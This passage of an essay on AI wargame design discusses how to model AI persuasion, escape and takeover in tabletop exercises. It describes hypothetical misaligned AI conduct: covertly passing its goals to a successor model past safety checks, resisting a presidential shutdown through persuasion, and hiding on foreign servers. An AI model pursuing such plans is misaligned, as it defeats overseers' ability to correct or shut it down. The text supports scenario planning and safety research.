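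Persuasion also wears off. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. If the AI's effect shrank by the same proportion each three-month round, a little over half would survive each one. A facilitator could require a new roll every round for the AI to keep a senator on its side. Any order the senator had already signed would stand, so an AI player would do best to persuade the senator just before a decision.

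Slow, hidden influence looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a twenty-sided die, the open conversation gives a +4 bonus and the eight weeks of hints give no bonus.

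These 21 points compare conversation with no persuasion at all, while the +3 compares AI with human experts, so a designer shouldn't add the +4 to the +3. The experiment tested ordinary users on a topic that had to come up naturally. An AI adviser to a president would have many more openings and could choose which facts to report. But the result is evidence against the common picture of AI advisers gradually persuading everyone without anyone noticing.

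The player who described the AI Futures game with competing factions had similar doubts. The player thought AIs in the exercise could effectively take over the world by persuasion early in the game, before they were superhuman at it, and wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the striking results from studies have not carried over to the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to the technology. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve than the studies suggest.

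A bonus taken from a study could be too generous in a game. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had agreed to a conversation with a stranger, and most had little at stake. A minister can decline to read the message, ask an old colleague for a second opinion or lose a job over the answer. The facilitator can handle the first obstacle by asking separately whether the AI can reach the minister at all, and the others by setting a higher target for the roll. But future AIs may be better persuaders than those in the study, so the scenario is worth running twice, once with the measured bonus and once with a much larger one.

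Dice work better for deciding whether the AI influences a senator whom nobody is playing than whether it influences the person playing the President. If a successful roll forces that player to cancel a shutdown, the exercise no longer shows what a president might decide. After a successful roll, the facilitator could instead change the President's situation, for example by announcing that most of the cabinet now opposes the shutdown. The player can still order the shutdown, but only against the cabinet's advice.

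## Successes granted by the facilitator

With a capability roll, the AI player doesn't have to write a persuasive message to a senator, but still has to think of approaching the senator. A superintelligence might get what it wanted in a way that nobody at the table would think of. Only a granted success lets a human player benefit from such a plan. The player names a result, and the facilitator decides whether an AI of that level would find some way to bring it about, without anyone having to say how.

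In the Washington exercise, players agreed at the end that the AI would outmanoeuvre everyone by means they couldn't think of. With this rule, the AI could have done so while the other players still had turns left to respond.

### From an aim to a result

The AI player first states an aim that will clearly be either met or unmet by the end of the round. "The energy secretary approves our new data centre" has about the right scope. "Gain influence over the government" is too vague for the facilitator to rule on, and granting "take over the world" would end the game.

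The facilitator then judges whether the aim is feasible. It helps to ask what stops skilled people from doing the same thing. A cleverer AI may have an idea they lack, but if they lack a factory, a signature or six months, the AI has to get those first. For example, it might design a better chip in an afternoon, but it couldn't have a million of them by the end of the month.

If the aim is feasible, the facilitator decides what the AI must give up to achieve it, such as a third of the compute it has diverted. The facilitator also decides what else changes in the game world as a result and what each of the other players notices.

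A facilitator who decides how the AI achieved a success may be making a choice that belongs to the player. Announcing that the AI seized a power station by killing the night shift, for example, makes a moral decision on the AI's behalf. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick et al., 2022) summarises a talk at the US Naval War College in which the political scientist Reid Pauly described a similar case, from a Cold War wargame he had found in the archives. The team playing the Soviet Union had written an order for a pre-emptive nuclear strike as a contingency, and the game went nuclear before the team had the chance to give the order. An audience member thought the organisers should have asked the team first, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

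### One aim, two facilitators

Suppose the AI is helping to train its company's next model, and each round represents three months. The AI player says, "The next model will share my goals instead of the company's." Nobody in the room could explain how to do this, because researchers have no reliable way to give a model a chosen set of goals. But in the scenario, the AI is already better at research than anyone at the company.

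| Step | Strict facilitator | Generous facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The problem has defeated everyone so far, so the AI succeeds only in part | The AI is better than everyone who has tried, so it succeeds fully |
| Cost | All the compute it could divert this round | Nothing beyond its normal work |
| Consequences | The next model shares some of the AI's goals | The next model shares all of them and takes over the company's security |
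| What others notice | The safety lead sees an odd test result and a gap in the training records | Nothing |

The strict ruling leaves the safety lead with a clue to follow, and the company can still delay the release. After the generous ruling, the human players start the next round trusting a model that works against them, and they will probably lose. Both facilitators could defend their decisions, because nobody has seen a superhuman researcher attempt this.

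Small differences in facilitators' generosity compound over a game. A takeover might need five granted successes. If one facilitator grants each with 80% probability and another with 40%, the AI takes over in about 33% of the first facilitator's games and 1% of the second's, even if the players behave identically.

Hearing that the AI succeeded also doesn't help a company learn how to protect its training process. Granting success is useful in exercises about what people do after a safeguard fails, but it is a poor way to find out how the safeguard might fail. The facilitator can recover some of that information by asking the player for as much of the plan as they can supply, then granting only the missing step. For example, the player might propose hiding the AI's goals in the next model's training data, and the facilitator might grant only that the data passes the company's checks.

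### Written rules and expert judgement

Granted successes are an extreme form of free adjudication, the method behind free Kriegsspiel. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) compares free adjudication with rigid and semi-rigid adjudication, using definitions from a Naval War College handbook. In free adjudication, the adjudicators decide results using their professional judgement and experience. Rigid adjudication relies instead on predetermined rules, data and procedures, while semi-rigid adjudication lets the lead adjudicator change the result the rules give.

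Rigid rules leave less room for bias, and players can work out their chances before they act. According to War Room, however, strict rules can simplify events until they no longer resemble reality, and learning the rules distracts players from the lesson. Written rules also cover only the actions their author thought of. In an exercise about superintelligence, the AI player needs granted successes for the actions they leave out.

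Free adjudication can handle any action. The wargaming course site opanalytics.ca jokes that seminar games have no rules, then explains that the rules are too complicated for almost anyone to write down. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) reports that free and semi-rigid methods became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870.

But Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's wargames, argued at the forum recorded by Burns and colleagues that an expert's judgement is also a set of rules. These rules are in the expert's head instead of on paper, and they depend on experience that varies from person to person. He doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from a ship, because nobody has had much practice. A facilitator ruling on a superintelligence has no experience of one to draw on.

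In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) found that common adjudication methods become unreliable on novel problems for which there is little experience or data. He blamed this partly on the assumption that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are really the dominant players. Facilitators are especially dominant when they grant successes, because they decide how clever the AI is, even though the AI player chooses what it wants.

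The wargame designer Jeremy Sepinsky made the best case for judgement at the same forum. He said that when a game explores new technology, nobody knows what numbers to put into a model, so a debate among experts may be as good as anything available. He added that people should believe the resulting story only as far as they trust its authors.

Epstein measured how much less consistent free adjudication is than adjudication from a rulebook. The test used 378 actions from nine scripted games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each action came with a fixed roll of a twenty-sided die, and the judge decided what number the roll had to reach. Two AI models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judged all the actions more than once. Judging the same actions again changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the judges could only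 adjust a target from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when they set the target themselves.

A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only how often actions succeeded would have seen little sign that different actions were succeeding.

Conclusions that relied on fewer rulings were more likely to change when a judge repeated its work. One conclusion, that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work, relied on 15 rulings across the nine games, and the number of games that supported it changed with every repeat. Another relied on 190 rulings, and repeating the work changed it in only one game. An AI takeover that follows from one or two granted successes is more like the first conclusion, because it also relies on few rulings.

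The experiment measured consistency, and no one knows which rulings were correct. A human facilitator who remembers earlier rulings and knows the whole state of the game might be more consistent than these models. But the models had the player's estimate of the odds and a list of arguments for and against each action, while a facilitator granting a success may know only what the player is trying to achieve.

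### The Endgame

In 2026, about 40 people in Berkeley tested *The Endgame*, a game that D. Scott Phoenix had designed for a conference of AI executives. Over three rounds, teams representing AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI made deals and declared actions. The AI team had three players. According to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, whose author took part, teams had no resources to spend and no explicit limit on what they could do in a turn. If OpenAI's players wanted to release a new model, or China's wanted to launch a cyberattack, they declared it and the game master decided what happened.

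The author complained that players couldn't tell what the game master would allow. They didn't know whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert as its action, whether it could do something else as well, or whether an action could destroy the whole AI industry. Phoenix relied on players to stay in character and not give themselves unlimited powers. But a team that expects a strict ruling will ask for less than one that expects a generous one, so the bolder team can get further with the same powers.

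This freedom also gave the AI team no advantage over the others, because every team had it. A granted success represents superhuman planning only if the human players have to explain how they will do things and the AI player doesn't. Some of the playtesters weren't sure whether the AI team was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing powerful models, and a game master can't judge what an AI could achieve without knowing which it is.

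Phoenix had reason to keep the rules light, since 40 people had to learn them quickly. The AI Futures player who felt limited by how much time the game master had for quick rulings had the same complaint about *The Endgame*, which took only an hour and a half, but thought the two games had taught about the same amount.

A game master may have little time to rule on each action. Forty players in teams of three make about 13 teams. If each team takes one action and the game master has ten minutes for rulings, each action gets about 46 seconds. Professional games have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Burns and colleagues, players in one Naval War College game submitted an average of 683 orders per move. A single umpire with two hours to rule on them would have about ten seconds for each, which is one reason the college uses teams of adjudicators.

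### Successes written into the scenario

In Robot Insurgency, the RAND exercise in which the US National Security Council faces rogue AI agents, the facilitator doesn't need to rule on whether the AI succeeds. Everything the agents achieve is scripted before play begins, and the players can only respond. The agents' first attack, on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and by the second turn they have begun taking over factories.

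RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October. The four runs had 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former US government officials. Because every group faced nearly the same attack, the researchers could compare the groups' reactions without wondering whether a more generous facilitator explained the differences. The players could also spend the whole session on their response.

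In every run, the players' plans depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. This is the most useful finding, and it holds regardless of how the agents got in. If China was responsible, the players wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both, so they asked for a faster way to identify the source of an attack and a private channel to Beijing.

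Other findings follow more directly from the script. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. But the writers had chosen how far the agents would spread, so this is weak evidence that responding to a real attack would be hopeless.

The players also had no chance to stop the agents between the two turns. A group that recommended isolating suspicious data centres in the first turn would still find the agents everywhere in the second. When players proposed counterattacks, from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, nobody could respond as the AI by moving to other servers or threatening to retaliate. The players also wanted to understand the agents' motives and find a way to communicate with them, but the agents had no known motives and never replied. A person playing the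 AI could have bargained with the players or lied to them.

Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might give players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or start from a country with better-protected infrastructure. That would show how these preparations change the discussion, although the scenario's writers would still decide how well they worked. A designer could also write two versions of the second turn, one for groups that cut off the data centres in time and one for groups that didn't. The players' first decision would then affect the second turn without the addition of an AI player.

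### Making rulings fairer

Facilitators who rule during play can publish some limits in advance. Instructors at the Army War College kept having to look up facts such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours. War Room recommends giving everyone agreed figures, which would speed up rulings and stop competitive students from calling them unfair. An AI exercise could publish limits that apply however clever the AI becomes, such as "it can't run without chips" or "it can't reach a computer that has no connection and no visitors". The AI player's private capability card can then list what the AI achieves automatically at its present level. The facilitator may still depart from the card, which makes the method semi-rigid.

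Requiring players to spend resources on an action answers some of the questions that troubled players of *The Endgame*. Under the limits proposed in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, new chip factories would need a lot of talent, money and time, so a team could check whether it had enough to build one in Texas before asking. Having to spend resources on a granted success also keeps the AI player from requesting everything at once. The facilitator should set the amount before hearing how badly the player wants the result, or it may become another way to refuse.

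Using two judges can reduce the influence of one person's opinions about AI. Epstein describes a method from the wargame designer Tom Mouat in which everyone estimates the odds independently, then all reveal their estimates together. In an AI exercise, two judges could each write down the chance that an AI of this level would reach its aim. If both write at least 90%, it succeeds, and if both write 10% or less, it fails. Otherwise the facilitator averages the two estimates and rolls dice. For example, estimates of 90% and 50% average 70%, so the AI succeeds on a roll of 7 or higher on a twenty-sided die.

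This only helps if the judges have different views, because two colleagues who both expect superintelligence to be unstoppable will agree for the same reason. The judges also need to be quick. The Naval Postgraduate School found that a panel of experts who can't reach a conclusion can badly delay a game. At the forum recorded by Burns and colleagues, Jeff Appleget, who teaches wargaming at the school, recommended that organisers try out the panel beforehand. Agreement also doesn't prove that a ruling is reliable. In Epstein's test, the panel's rulings differed from the rulebook's about as often when its four members broadly agreed as when they were far apart.

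The easiest remedy is for the facilitator to record a one-sentence reason for each ruling, such as "Granted because the AI writes the training code and only two people review it." If the company later hires more reviewers, the facilitator knows that the same request should be harder to grant. At the debrief, a player who disagrees can dispute the assumption about the reviewers instead of the whole result, and organisers can run the game again with that assumption changed. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among wargamers that players accept defeat if they understand why they lost, but could not trace it to a published source.

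Reasons matter even more when a language model makes the rulings. *AI Native Games* (2026), a survey of games built around AI, warns that when a model decides whether actions succeed, its opacity affects how fair the decisions seem to players. The Army War College let a language model recommend outcomes without giving it criteria. The model generated its own, including how well each plan balanced risk against decisiveness, and these happened to resemble what the course taught. The model sometimes made things up, so the instructors checked its reports before the students saw them.

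A player's wording can also sway a ruling. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests whether persuasive phrasing changes how language models rule on the same action in a role-playing game. The models decide whether the action needs a dice roll or simply succeeds, which is close to a facilitator's decision about whether to grant a success. A facilitator can reduce the risk by rewriting each request as one plain sentence before the judge, human or model, sees it.

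## Several people playing one AI

If organisers simply grant the AI a success, it can win without anyone working out how. Organisers who want to see a plan can put more people on the AI's side and hope that one of them thinks of a good one. They might use a small team that confers and then gives a single decision, or have each member run one of the AI's areas of skill. They could also let an online crowd suggest and vote on the AI's moves.

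In 2019, according to Breaking Defense, the Army War College discussed giving the AI's side more players, to imitate a machine that considers more options at once and finds a wider range of strategies. In a computer game, that side could also post the board on the internet and collect hundreds of suggestions for its next move, while its opponents could only brainstorm among themselves. The college also proposed splitting the opposing team between separate rooms to slow its communication. This adds to the AI side's advantage, because commanders who can't talk freely can't pool their ideas.

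### Three people at one table

Three people played the AI in *The Endgame*, but according to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, OpenAI, the US government, the investors and the public also had three players each. The AI's team size therefore gave it no advantage in how many options it could consider. A designer who wants the AI to have that advantage has to give it more players than any other team.

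The playtesters may have been unsure whether this team was an AI or people using one partly because three people whispering at a table look a lot like a gang of hackers. The difference matters in play because the police can arrest hackers and a company can cut off their access to its model, but neither works against an AI that runs itself on its own servers. The proposal's author would have the people playing the public play any hackers, and the AI team play only an AI acting on its own. The facilitator could prevent the confusion by announcing at the start, "These three players are one AI system, and no human gives it orders."

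The same author objects to making three investors share one pool of money, because real investors want different things and should act separately. A team playing one AI has the opposite problem, because its members are supposed to want the same things but may not, even if they sit together.

### One specialism each

In The Treacherous Turn, the players share control of a misaligned AI, and the game master plays the humans who oppose it. The game began as a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try AI safety research. Kokotajlo (2023), who mentored the project, recommended the game in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!* as a way to think from a hostile AI's point of view. Someone with firm views on how advanced AI will arrive, what safety measures companies will use and what the law will require could write those views into a scenario and let other people attack it.

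Each player typically controls one specialisation and manages its upgrades and insights, according to the page on The Treacherous Turn's web tool. Players write plans in a shared log as they brainstorm, then mark in green the ones the AI has carried out. The AI's compute points are also shared, so a player who wants to use a speciality has to persuade the others that it is worth the points.

The starter scenario shows how the specialisms interact. A game-playing AI plays an unfamiliar game in which it scores points for expressions of human happiness. In an early playtest version, the AI was in a nursing home, looking for a way onto the internet. The Treacherous Turn's download page lists the AI's skills as physical, agentic and epistemic theory, which roughly cover objects, other agents and knowledge. It has no digital theory, although digital obstacles are prominent. The players can't just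 hack a locked computer, so they might have to combine the AI's other skills, perhaps by working out which nurse knows the password and persuading her to log in.

This gives every player something to do, which a team with one spokesperson may not. It represents copies of an AI less well, because each copy has all of the model's skills. A copy talking to the nurse would not have to ask another copy how to persuade someone.

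One of the designers said that the team had optimised the game almost entirely for fun, since nobody would learn from it otherwise, and that the realism added to the fun. The designer was replying to a reader who complained that the announcement led with usefulness for AI safety instead of fun. The starter scenario rewards risks and outlandish plans, and its setbacks are informative rather than punishing. A real AI hiding from its developers might have only one chance, so a group that bluffs its way out of the nursing home learns more about the kinds of plan an AI could try than about how often those plans would work.

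### What the best of several plans is worth

Suppose each member of a team independently thinks of one plan, and the quality of people's plans follows a bell curve. The spread of a bell curve is usually measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of plans fall within one standard deviation of the average. The table shows how good the best plan is likely to be. The last column assumes that the team's ratings of its plans have a correlation of only 0.5 with the plans' true quality, where 1 would be perfect judgement and 0 would be guesswork.

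| Players | Expected best plan, in standard deviations above average | Share of single plans it beats | Expected plan chosen with poor judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 90% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.4% | 1.25 |

The first two extra players add 0.85 standard deviations, and the next seven add only 0.69. Going from three players to 100 roughly triples the gain over a single player.

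A team gets the full benefit only if it recognises its best plan. Ten people with poor judgement end up with a slightly worse plan than three people with perfect judgement. A team of any size that chose at random would do no better than one person. The gain also shrinks if the members think alike. If the quality of any two members' plans correlates at 0.5, perhaps because they all trained at the same ministry, the best of ten plans is only about 1.1 standard deviations above average.

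These figures can help an organiser decide whom to invite. One player whose plans are typically a standard deviation better than other people's is worth about as much as four average players who always pick their best plan. A team's advantage also depends on the size of the other teams. An AI team of ten has an expected advantage of 0.69 standard deviations over a government team of three, which is less than a team of three has over a single player.

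The calculation assumes that each team member has an idea and the team then chooses one. Real teams also talk, and one member's half-formed idea may help another find a plan that neither would have found alone. Researchers have tested whether this happens by comparing groups with the best individual among the same number of people working alone.

### Real groups and their best members

A 2006 experiment by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues had encouraging results. Jarrett (2006), in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, describes how 760 students tried to work out which letters stood for which numbers in as few turns as possible. In each turn, they proposed a sum, such as A + B, and the researchers gave the answer in letters. The students then guessed the value of one letter, and the researchers told them whether they were right.

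Groups of three, four and five beat the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals on arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits.

Success on such puzzles may not carry over to strategy. *The Task Space* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 1,231 people do 20 different tasks at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26%. The groups' results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

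The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could demonstrate that an answer was correct. In a word puzzle, everyone can see that a member has found a valid word. Groups did not beat their best members at writing an advertisement. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals*, uncertainty about which answer was best led to conflict, which hurt performance.

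Planning as an AI team is more like writing an advertisement than solving a word puzzle, because nobody can prove that blackmailing a minister would work better than bribing a server company, at least until the facilitator rules. A team will therefore probably plan better than an average AI player, but it may do no better than its strongest member would have done alone.

A designer could supply the missing judgement by letting the team submit three plans and having the facilitator pick the strongest and rule on it. The team then gets close to the 0.85 in the table even if its members can't agree. This would represent an AI that is better than people at predicting which of its plans will work. However, it triples the facilitator's reading, and it helps only if the facilitator judges plans better than the players do.

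Teams lose time as well as judgement. In a half-hour round, six people who talk in turn have five minutes each. People also lose ideas while they wait to speak, which psychologists call "production blocking". *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* describes an experiment in which groups whose members could speak at any time produced as many ideas as people working separately, while groups that took turns produced fewer. Discussion has benefits too, since another person's idea can prompt a new one, as *Stimulated by Novelty* points out. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, thinking of ways to group foods, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best person working alone, which is a small gain for the work of three or six people.

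Larger teams make some of these problems worse. *The more the merrier* found that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate, and notes that coordination becomes harder as teams grow. Teams that discuss freely can also settle too quickly on a few ideas. *Making better decisions in groups* describes a remedy called the Delphi method, in which people write down their opinions and reasons privately, a moderator circulates an anonymous summary, and everyone can revise their view before the next cycle. A short version fits into a half-hour game round. The AI players could spend five minutes writing plans in silence, five reading them all, and the remaining twenty improving the two most promising.

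### Kasparov against the World

A much larger team, such as a crowd, can play one side by voting on each move. In June 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov began an online game against "the World", a team open to anyone who wanted to vote. After each of his moves, voters had 24 hours to choose a reply, and the World played the move with the most votes. Four experts aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters over four months, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move.

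The World lasted 62 moves. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, Kasparov later said he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. An earlier champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd with a weaker system for coordinating. Nielsen credits much of the difference to Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion and one of the four advisers. She took ideas from the public forum and from grandmasters, and she kept an open record of possible moves and the best replies, so voters could see which ideas had already been refuted. Bean reported at the time, in *Chess Dispute*, that the World had played her recommendation on 53 of the first 57 moves.

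Commentators disagree about how much the crowd contributed. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the official advisers' moves, and that 10 to 20 regulars emerged as the forum's respected analysts. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought that Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman had really done the work. He added that Kasparov's advantages shrink when opponents have a day to look up openings and try out moves on a board. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions, which Krush had brought together.

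Both accounts suggest that organisation mattered more than the number of players. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Such votes rarely did harm because they were spread over many bad ideas, while sensible voters concentrated on two or three good ones.

The voting system broke down near the end. At move 51, the World narrowly chose a weaker move than the one the forum's analysts wanted, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible. A forum member, Martin Sims, then cast about 250 votes, 5% of the total, for a move that gave away the queen. At move 58, Krush received Kasparov's move late because an email was delayed, and Microsoft never posted her recommendation. The voters picked a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Many then voted to sacrifice the queen in protest, and Microsoft threw those votes out. Three moves later,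 51% voted to resign.

Later analysis showed that the World had already made the losing mistake at move 54, so the late email did not turn a certain draw into a loss. But from there a perfect player would have needed another 83 moves to force checkmate, and Kasparov did not find the winning route when he analysed the game straight afterwards.

More recent games confirm that a bigger crowd doesn't reliably play better. In 2024, the former champion Viswanathan Anand checkmated a crowd of about 70,000 in 24 moves (McShane, 2024). In 2025, a crowd of 143,000 forced Magnus Carlsen to a draw in 32 moves (Michigan Public, 2025). But on the crowd's fifth move, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and that move finished only 700 votes behind the one that won the vote, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*.

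### Giving the AI to an audience

In 2026, a reader of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested that an online audience ("chat") could play the AI by following the game and working out the AI's moves together. The reader argued that the audience could handle far more information than the players in the room, which would make the AI much smarter.

The chess games suggest that the audience would need more time than a tabletop exercise allows. Carlsen's opponents wrote over 30,000 forum comments in six weeks, or more than 900 per move. At five seconds per comment, one person would need about 80 minutes to read the comments on one move, but many exercises have half-hour rounds. An organiser could run the game over several weeks, with a day or more per round. In a shorter game, the audience could send in ideas while two or three people act as Krush did, discarding the hopeless ones and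 making the final choice.

Secrecy is harder to arrange. Kasparov could read much of his opponents' discussion and used it extensively to plan his moves, but he still had to beat the moves they found. An AI's plan to hide on servers in another country is worthless once the person playing the President has seen it in the chat. The human players could promise not to look, but hundreds of viewers could still tip them off. A closed group of invited strategists would be safer, and it would also prevent the human side from voting for bad AI moves. Bean pointed out that Microsoft never explained what would have stopped Kasparov from doing the same to his opponents.

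A crowd is therefore most useful before the game. Organisers could publish the opening situation, ask several hundred people how the AI might escape, and give the best suggestions to the AI player as a private file. This gives the AI player the breadth of ideas that the War College wanted, without a vote or a deadline. The file will be less useful once the human players do something its contributors didn't expect.

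### Many conversations, one character

The clearest advantage of a team is that it can give each human player more attention. Suppose ten human players each want the AI's advice during a half-hour negotiation. One person playing the AI has three minutes for each of them, while a team of three has nine. One member can talk to the President while another bargains with Beijing and the third writes the AI's secret orders. A real AI could give everyone the full half-hour at once, so the extra players bring the game closer to the scenario even if none of them is especially good at strategy.

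Each member then has to learn what the others heard. A shared log like the one in The Treacherous Turn helps, though members can't read it while talking. The facilitator could give the AI team two minutes after each negotiation to compare notes before it commits to its actions. If the members speak through one spokesperson, they avoid contradicting each other, but they lose the parallel conversations that made the team worthwhile.

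The people playing the AI may also disagree about its character. One player might promise the President that the AI will accept a shutdown, while another tells Beijing that it never would. The other players could reasonably conclude that the AI is lying, or that it has split into factions, when two people have interpreted the role differently. Copies of a real model can also behave differently, depending on what they have read, but they don't have the separate careers, politics and appetites for risk that human players do. The organisers can reduce the problem by giving the team a written, ranked list of the AI's goals, making any member's promise binding on all of them, and letting one member settle disputes.

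However the team is arranged, it won't have ideas beyond human reach. Groups can beat their best members on puzzles with checkable answers, but Krush alone suggested the World's most celebrated move against Kasparov, an unexpected queen move on its tenth turn, and the crowd voted for it. A team therefore suits a scenario in which the AI is roughly equivalent to a large staff of human experts working at the same time. If the AI is supposed to think of things no expert would, the team can still handle the AI's conversations, but its plans will need help from a capability roll or a granted success.

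## Do the devices represent AI advantages or only handicap the humans?

A device can change who wins without representing why an AI would be stronger. Suppose the AI wins half the time in each of two versions of an exercise. In one, it gets an extra action every round because it does two months of planning in a day. In the other, the President has to make every decision in ninety seconds. The short clock is only a handicap. It teaches players to decide quickly, which is little use to a real president who has three months. Players facing the extra action might learn to add a human sign-off that the AI has to wait for, which could also slow a real AI.

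### Four tests of a faithful device

A device represents an AI's advantage faithfully if it meets four conditions:

- It works by the same route as the real advantage. If an AI would win by reading more reports than its opponents, the AI player should win by knowing what the reports say.
- Its size rests on a measurement, or at least on an argument that other people can check.
- It carries the real advantage's costs and limits. Copies need chips, and a fast thinker still has to wait for deliveries.
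- It leaves opponents the responses they would really have, such as cutting a cable or refusing to talk.

The table applies these tests to each device in its usual form.

| Device | Same route? | Basis for its size | Real costs and limits? | Real responses left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer clock for the AI player | Yes, more thought per decision | An exact ratio, but far smaller than a real AI's | Yes, actions take effect at the usual time | Yes |
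| Shorter clock for the humans | No, people just think less well | Sound only for a crisis of known length | No | No, they lose time for advice |
| Extra actions | Partly, because each gets less thought | Amdahl's law, with a guessed share of thinking | Only if waiting time counts | Only if others can act in between |
| Late orders for opponents | Yes for staff work, no for other delays | How long each kind of order takes | Only if the AI's own orders can be slow too | Too few if every order is late |
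| Instructions written in advance | Yes, for events too fast for people | Known reaction times | Only with a penalty for false alarms | Yes, if players can prepare enough of them |
| Separate pieces for groups of copies | Yes, for work that splits up | Chips per copy | Only if isolated groups can't share news | Yes, they can hunt each group |
| Compute budget | Yes | Forecasts of chips, but invented prices for actions | Yes | Yes, they can withhold or seize chips |
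| Fresher or fuller reports | Yes | How long analysts need | Only if obvious events reach everyone at once | Yes, they can hide or deceive |
| Access to opponents' messages | Yes, if the AI has a way in | Little evidence | Only if the AI has to gain access first | Only if they have another way to talk |
| Hidden actions and abilities | Yes | Little evidence on how often tests miss things | Only if hidden acts leave traces | Only if they can inspect the AI |
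| Capability roll | No, the player needs no worked-out method | Measured for persuasion, mostly guessed elsewhere | Only if failure has consequences | Yes, through opposed rolls |
| Granted success | No, nobody has to find the plan | The facilitator's opinion | Only if the AI gives something up | Only if the success leaves clues |
| Success written into the scenario | No | The writers' opinion | Whatever the writers include | Only after the event |
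| Several people playing one AI | Partly, more ideas but still human ones | Experiments on groups | Partly, since discussion takes time | Yes |
| A current AI model in the seat | Yes, within its present abilities | No setting needed | Today's limits only | Yes |

Of these devices, a compute budget is the best representation of an AI advantage and a shorter clock for the humans is the worst. Real AIs run on chips, so an AI player who runs short of compute has the same problem as the AI in the scenario, and a government player who blocks a chip delivery is doing something a real government could do.

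Capability rolls and granted successes stand in for plans that nobody in the room can think of, so by design they don't reproduce how a real AI would arrive at those plans. No device in the table lets a human player arrive at better-than-human plans the way a real AI would.

Most of the failures on costs and responses are quick to fix. A facilitator can let the security team act between two of the AI's actions, or make a secret transfer leave a log entry. Missing measurements are harder to supply, because someone has to do the research first.

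### Choosing the result in advance

A sceptic could object that a designer can produce any win rate by adjusting the numbers, so the result only reflects the settings. Suppose a takeover needs four successful rolls on a twenty-sided die, each with a target of 11, and one failure ends the attempt. The AI takes over in 6% of games with no modifier, 32% with +5 and 66% with +8. If an organiser reported that the AI had won two games out of three, that result would mostly reflect the choice of +8.

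The objection is right about single win rates, but an organiser can also compare results across settings. For example, the organiser could compare games with and without a second company reviewer for the AI's code, which would raise the number of rolls a takeover needs from four to five.

| AI's modifier | Takeovers with four rolls | Takeovers with five rolls | Share of takeovers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
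| 0 | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| +5 | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| +8 | 66% | 59% | 10% |

The second reviewer helps at every setting, but the size of the benefit depends on the modifier. A designer who tried only +8 might conclude that reviewers are hardly worth hiring, while one who tried only 0 would think they halve the risk.

All three settings also assume that the AI has to get past the reviewer. An AI player might instead bribe the reviewer or wait until they go on holiday. Adjusting the modifier would not reveal these options, which is the reason to play the game instead of just calculating the result.

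Readers need to see the settings for comparisons to help them. Epstein quotes a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, which described the opposite of a valid wargame as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". A takeover rate published without the modifier used to produce it could easily fit that description.

### Studying the humans

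Another reply to the sceptic is that many exercises study how people respond, so it doesn't matter much who wins. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (2024), which treats wargames as thought experiments, gives a version of this view. It argues that the validity of what a game reveals depends less on whether players' decisions succeed than on whether those decisions faithfully reflect how the players understand the situation. It adds that success is a poor measure when dice partly decide it.

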